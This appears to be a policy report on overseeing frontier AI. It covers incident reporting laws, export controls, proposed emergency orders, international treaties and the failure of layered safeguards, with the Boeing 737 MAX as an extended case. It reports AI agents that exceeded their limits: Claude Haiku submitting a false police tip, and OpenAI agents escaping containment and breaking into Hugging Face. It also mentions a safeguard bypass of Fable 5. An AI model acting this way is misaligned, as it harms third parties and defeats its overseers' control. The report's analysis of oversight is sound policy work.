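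On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

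The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told them nine days later. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to check much sooner what its models were doing on live websites.

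### What developers must report

California and the European Union already have incident reporting rules. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also license private verifiers, would create a federal reporting rule.

| Rule | Incidents covered | Deadline for the first report |
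|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Catastrophic harm; stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, if someone dies or is injured; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| EU code of practice, in force for signatories | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
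| FRONTIER Act, a bill | As in SB 53, but stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. The law's requirement of death or injury is an even bigger weakness when model weights are stolen. If a thief copied a dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, and by then there might be copies all over the world.

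The FRONTIER Act would fix that, but it does not define "loss of control". A company could argue that it never lost control of agents it was later able to shut down. The bill would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially, which could help when a victim notices a break-in first, as Hugging Face did. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public. A developer that reported late could be fined up to $1 million a day.

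From 2028, officials would send Congress and the president a yearly summary of incidents, without naming companies, but the bill does not require them to publish it. Such a summary would do little to help another developer avoid the same failure, whereas in its public reports the NTSB explains what went wrong. The bill does not create a separate investigator. The official who received the reports would also license the verifiers and write the rules, so might have to investigate a failure the office had caused. The bill's reporting rules also do not stop the government from using a report to penalise the company that sent it.

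The bill as introduced in July would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but the revision Trahan outlined in November would leave stronger state laws in force.

Shorter deadlines would have changed little in the OpenAI case. The company disclosed its role two days after the alert that led it to investigate, which would have met even the 72-hour limit. OpenAI now wants California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a duty would address the weeks when OpenAI missed or misread the warnings. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information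 about serious incidents.

Public databases fill part of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that anyone can search, with entries such as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). But that entry's short summary is AI-generated, and a database built from public reports will contain few of the near misses that companies keep to themselves.

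### How the Commerce Department held back Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to force a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a safer version of its more powerful Mythos 5. An Amazon researcher then found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

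On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees working in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

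The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that the methods for bypassing the safeguards were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns. Both could be right, since a common flaw can still be dangerous in a model with unusual hacking ability.

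On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

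The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services. Lawyers had not seen the department treat access to a model as an export before. Unlike a shipped machine or file, the model stays on the developer's computers while a customer abroad sends it questions.

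Export law was quick to use but poorly suited to the danger. The letter based its licence requirement on users' nationality, so an American criminal would not have needed a licence. The restriction affected Americans only because Anthropic could not distinguish its users by nationality. The 2018 law also exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review, so the company had little choice but to negotiate.

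### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a power designed for AI. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The process would have five steps:

1. **Preliminary decision.** The Secretary consults the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement.
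2. **Provisional order.** The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to request one. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, must share the information behind the order, and has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
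4. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.
5. **Court review.** The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

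Every order must specify what would allow the Secretary to lift it. If the company asks for the order to be lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The deadlines leave officials little time. If a company requested a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary could not issue another against the same activity without materially different facts.

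The company would also be unable to challenge a provisional order in court until the government issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model could lose about $2.5 billion over 45 days. If no final order followed, it would never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the government was right to issue the provisional order.

The government bears the burden of proof, whereas the operator of a North Sea oil platform has to show that the platform is safe. Putting the burden on the government makes it harder for officials to shut down a company on a pretext. But the company has most of the evidence, and the bill would require only the largest developers to have a licensed verifier, who could see that evidence and warn the Secretary.

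The standard is also high, because the bill defines a catastrophe by the same thresholds as SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below them, so the Secretary would have had to show that something far worse was impending to suspend the research model. An emergency order is a poor response to a series of smaller warnings. Trahan's revision would address this by letting officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

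The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter sent for that reason would be unenforceable. But officials could still use export law if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military.

### What can still be stopped after release

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because its customers used the model through computers the company controlled. OpenAI could likewise end the tests its agents were running in. Stopping a hosted model is technically easy, but it becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and other businesses come to depend on the model. A government may then hesitate to act until the danger is obvious.

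A partial restriction is less disruptive. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block certain users or purposes, or ban a model only while a particular safeguard was missing. For example, the Secretary could stop the public from using a model for security research while hospitals kept using it to summarise patient records. This would work only if the developer could reliably tell the uses apart. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it could not reliably identify its users' nationalities. Businesses can also prepare for a shutdown by keeping an older model or a second supplier ready.

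Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 because they knew which airlines flew it, but nobody knows everyone who has a copy of an AI model whose weights are public. Anyone can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. The developer can stop offering the weights but cannot delete the copies other people have made. Developers also cannot delete stolen copies of weights they never released.

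An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. But it would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights earlier and worked alone, and it would be hard to enforce abroad.

Governments could still slow the spread of a banned model. The largest models need many expensive chips, so most people would have to rent computing power from a cloud company, which could refuse to run the model. Platforms that share models could remove its files. These measures would hinder casual users more than a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group, and they would fail sooner if someone made a smaller version that kept the dangerous ability.

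The last reliable chance to stop such a model is therefore before anyone publishes or steals its weights. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including some with public weights, to match the hacking abilities seen in July soon. Once they do, protection will depend more on fixing the systems they could attack, as selected organisations did in the two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

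## International agencies and joint projects

An American emergency order would not slow a developer in another country. Many companies and governments that worry about AI therefore say they would slow down only if their rivals did too. An international agreement could commit them all to slowing down, provided each can check what the others are doing.

### Why each side has reason to continue

Suppose countries A and B are both developing a dangerous technology. Each can slow down to work on safety or continue at full speed. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, with 4 as the best.

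| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, because it gains a lead if B slows and avoids falling behind if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2, although both would prefer to slow together and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies competing for the same customers can face it too.

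If the countries can verify restraint, each can promise to slow only as long as the other does. Suppose A cheats, and inspectors have a probability p of catching it before it gains a decisive lead. If they catch it, B resumes work and A gets 2. If they miss it, A gets 4. Cheating is worth 2p + 4(1 − p) on average, and keeping the promise is worth 3, so A does better by keeping it if p is above one half. Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating, but they have to catch more of it when the prize is larger. If winning the race were worth 12 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than nine cheats in ten.

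Verification does not help if a country would rather race than join a shared slowdown, as it might if it expects to win. In September 2026, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The lead may be shorter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years, so a lasting agreement would need many more members.

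### How nuclear inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A country under its safeguards declares what material it has and where. Inspectors compare this declaration with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. If a plant's records show that it received 500 kilograms of plutonium and shipped 420, inspectors should find 80 there. If they find only 70, the missing 10 kilograms are more than the 8 that the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

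This accounting can miss material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. The agency later gained wider access in countries that accept an additional agreement. Its powers had grown slowly from the start. Belfield recounts that its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model inspection agreement came about 13 years after its founding.

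The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, but its board can report them to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, adds some pressure because countries that do not accept safeguards face restrictions on nuclear imports. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty a few weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had warned about the programme, but other countries did not stop it.

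### How aviation standards cross borders

The International Civil Aviation Organization, another United Nations agency, sets common safety standards and audits each country's ability to enforce them, rather than inspecting every airline. It leaves enforcement to governments, which can refuse entry to aircraft from countries that fall short. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet the international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes until 2023.

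Airlines that want to fly abroad have a reason to support strict oversight at home. The same incentive would apply to an AI developer that depends on foreign customers or chips. It would be weaker for a developer with a large home market, and would hardly affect a secret military project.

### Agencies and agreements for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four possible bodies. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would review the science, as the United Nations' climate panel does for climate change, but would have far less research to draw on. Another, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, though companies might withhold the models. A third, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would bring useful AI to countries that cannot afford to build it, but would risk also spreading dangerous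 abilities.

An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might also check compliance, which would not be the main job of the other three bodies. It could ask countries to report on themselves, audit their regulators as in aviation, or inspect large data centres as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected countries to resist the more intrusive checks. As incentives, they suggested giving members access to AI technology and letting countries refuse imports of AI from places without certified oversight.

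Belfield proposes four institutions, the first of which would review training runs within a country. The second, an International AI Agency, would start by comparing companies' published safety commitments with what the companies did, and might eventually send inspectors to the largest data centres. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would bar exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. A country could not rely on a stockpile for long, because chips become outdated within a few years. The fourth is a joint development project.

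A registry would record each chip's location to help enforce the chip agreement. To check a location, an inspector could send the chip a coded challenge and time its reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip 8,000 kilometres away would take at least about 53 milliseconds to answer, so a faster reply would prove that the chip was closer.

Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the rivalry between the United States and China, China's objections to chip controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting each other's rules, but it could not show the United States that its main rival had slowed down, so the largest race would continue.

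### A treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want an agreement that stops the race. They think superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers would have to report runs above 10^22 in advance. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

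Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to sites declared to a new international agency. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their peak speed, would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not break the ban quickly. The agency would monitor the declared clusters and chip factories. If a majority of its council agreed, inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours.

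Limits on computing power would not be enough for long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a model that needs 10^25 operations today could fit under the ban in two years. The treaty would therefore also ban some research into better algorithms and chips. The agency could interview researchers and monitor where they work, but it would struggle to find a new algorithm that one person had worked out on paper.

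Member countries would enforce the treaty, starting with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb data centres, even in countries that never signed. This threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

The draft treaty has a 15-member council, whereas a later version by Scher and colleagues would initially put the United States and China in charge. They concede that their agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. People who think the chance is much smaller have less reason to accept them. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

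### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop most of it, that it is hard to detect, and that people disagree about its dangers.

Belfield replies that training a frontier model is a physical process and hard to hide. If 2024 trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

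This reply is strongest for counting chips. It helps inspectors less in controlling a finished model, because copying the weights leaves no gap in the records, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. Inspectors would also have to find out what each chip is doing, since the same chip can be used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions. The draft treaty suggests measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the results match.

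Those checks could expose trade or military secrets. A similar concern led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Belfield suggests having inspectors check only a random sample of chips for tampering with their monitoring features. An AI agency would also have less time than the IAEA had to develop such methods, because new models appear so often.

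### One project instead of several

Governments could also try to end a race by combining all the competitors' work into one project. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Belfield's version of a joint project for AI is a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. It would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allied governments shared the costs with the United States and private contractors did the work. Belfield ranked it above a private project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but ranked the national project first for security and the private one first for feasibility.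 These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and extra costs. China might also see an allied project much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, and race harder.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does:

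1. **Reporting.** Technical staff report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
2. **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
3. **A board with legal authority.** Technical experts on the board must approve major steps.
4. **Separate checks.** Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and another team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
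5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff track rival countries and plan for crises, such as stolen weights or a threatened attack.
6. **Verification research.** A dedicated team develops ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how much authority AI systems may have over the project's own research.

Staff would have to present a safety case before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The person who carries out emergency pauses would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

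The main advantage of a single project is that its members do not race each other. The project could apply the same conditions for pausing to all frontier work, without the exceptions that AI companies make in case a rival is careless. But it could still cut corners on safety if its leaders feared that another country was about to overtake it.

A single project would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could use the most capable AI against political opponents or other countries. An allied project would reduce this danger only if the other governments could block a decision by the United States.

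Outsiders might not notice the mistakes of a single secret project. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. In a single project, everyone might rely on the same flawed test. The auditors Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could catch some errors, but they would work inside the project and might come to share its assumptions. Evaluators from an allied government could repeat the most important tests independently.

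### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed to general principles and further talks, but not to international inspections of frontier AI. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work towards a shared understanding of AI's risks. The summit did not aim to set binding rules, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found no language of rivalry over AI in 71 official documents of the G20, a group of major economies. Governments give up little by avoiding such language, and some of them were restricting each other's access to chips during the same period.

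On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for G20 leaders to agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
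- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The standards would subject developers to outside checks but include no limit on training, no international inspectors and no penalties. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a similar global compact a year earlier, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*.

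The United States may be the hardest country to persuade. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member can weaken or block a text. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

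The United States and China made a narrower agreement in September, promising to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers when the other side calls.

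When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to always keep AI under human control. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

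Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Similarly, American and Chinese leaders may not accept inspectors until they conclude that winning the AI race would not keep them safe.

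## Why several layers of oversight can fail together

International inspectors would add one more check to those of safety teams, auditors and national agencies, but checks often share the same weaknesses. The usual reason for having several, an approach safety engineers call defence in depth, is that each will catch some of the dangers the others miss. This assumes that their weaknesses differ. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

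### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a safety team, an outside auditor and a government agency each miss 10 percent of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, 0.1 percent of dangerous models get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have the same cause, such as a flawed test that all three use. The models missed for that reason, 1 percent of the dangerous ones, pass every layer. About another 0.07 percent pass by chance. In all, about 1.1 percent of the dangerous models pass, almost 11 times as many as before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

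A fourth layer that used the same flawed test would reduce the total only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent, while halving the shared part of the misses would reduce it to about 0.6 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme case. Ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always failed in the same conditions. In the second case, nine of the ten would add no protection.

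### How Boeing changed the 737's flight controls

Boeing's 737 MAX passed several layers of checks before it began carrying passengers in 2017. To compete with a more efficient Airbus, Boeing had put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

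The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing let it work at low speed too and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later. Boeing tried the stronger version in a simulator but did not redo its analysis of what a failed sensor could do. An earlier version, on an air force tanker, had at least two sensors and acted only once each time it was triggered.

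Boeing relied on pilots as the last safeguard. It assumed they would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it immediately, so it classified the failure as "major" rather than "catastrophic". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) traces these assumptions to guidance from the FAA, which was supposed to check Boeing's work. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce a faulty sensor. A real sensor fault would also shake the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings, making the problem harder to diagnose.

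Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond in about four seconds, but Boeing had evidence that this assumption was unsafe. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

### Delegation and schedule pressure

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Most countries' aviation regulators do something similar, because manufacturers have expertise that the regulators lack. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of the stabiliser's main safety analysis, but it delegated that too in December.

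In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four of the employees who did this work knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA. Another asked colleagues in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

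Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. The company had also promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring a "greater certification and training impact".

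### What the FAA did not know

On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew. Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved the stronger version, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could act repeatedly.

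Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times and had described it as new. An international panel of aviation experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, helps reconcile the two accounts. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and may have had too few specialists on the project. In a passage quoted by the House committee, the panel explained that information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls if they had known all the details.

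### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches. Another crew took off in the same plane the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

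Every MAX was supposed to have an alert that came on when the two sensors disagreed, but on more than 80 percent of the planes it did not work. Boeing learned this in August 2017 but planned to wait until 2020 to fix it.

In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor fault triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Flight data suggest that the crew used the cut-off switches, but the plane was still badly out of balance. Power to the stabilizer motor apparently came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll from two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

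### The causes the layers shared

The MAX had five layers of protection: a design team, a safety analysis, Boeing's delegated staff, a federal agency and trained pilots. If each had an independent 1-in-10 chance of missing the danger, all five would have missed it 1 time in 100,000. But the layers shared several weaknesses.

| Shared cause | Safeguards it weakened |
|---|---|
| The assumption that pilots would react at once | Boeing's safety analysis, the FAA's review, and the pilots as the last defence |
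| The description of MCAS as a small addition | The FAA's scrutiny, pilot training and the manual |
| Pressure over cost and schedule | Boeing's managers and the employees who certified the plane for the FAA |
| A single faulty sensor | MCAS, and the pilots' ability to diagnose the problem |

Some of the mistakes had separate causes. The captain's incomplete report, for example, had nothing to do with Boeing's schedule, but it mattered only because the next crew had never heard of MCAS.

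### What changed afterwards

The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they detect a dangerously steep angle, and the FAA required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that targets several of the shared causes. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and must check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates judgements on critical systems. The FAA still delegates because it would need far more engineers to do all the work itself.

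Restoring independence proved difficult. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's new simulator tests, which were meant to check the failed assumption about pilots' reaction times. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed limits in the FAA's processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, but the auditors were still not sure the agency could spot the next serious danger at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel that workers had installed without its bolts blew off a nearly new MAX in flight, but nobody died.

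### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that reforms like these could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear power station has both properties. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

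Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, so operators thought it had closed. Other instrument readings led them to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow argued that extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each one adds parts that can interact in new ways. He also argued that tight coupling requires strict central control, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, and he thought no organisation could fully provide both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

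The MAX only partly fits this theory. One bad sensor did set off a confusing chain of effects that pilots had little time to understand. But Boeing employees had raised the main problems years earlier, so better management could have prevented the crashes.

### High-reliability organisations

From the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow's theory predicts. They spent time with air traffic controllers, a large electricity company and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck, with fuel and weapons nearby and a constantly changing crew.

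The researchers found that these organisations put safety ahead of output and trained constantly. Several people watched the same operation and listened to each other's radio channels. In routine work, orders came down the ranks, but in an emergency the person who knew most took charge, and even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases ashore while the crew searched, and the next day they publicly praised the sailor for reporting the loss.

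Critics replied that the Berkeley team had chosen organisations with good records, so its work could not show that these habits had made them safe. A navy can also afford spare people and constant practice. Both sides could explain away awkward evidence, Perrow's supporters by treating a long safe period as luck and the Berkeley team's supporters by treating an accident as proof that the organisation had let its habits slip. La Porte and Rochlin denied that the two theories were rivals, since they had never claimed that any organisation could avoid failure forever.

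### Sagan's study of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability theory to do better, because the United States had kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without an accidental detonation or war. He then searched military records for near misses.

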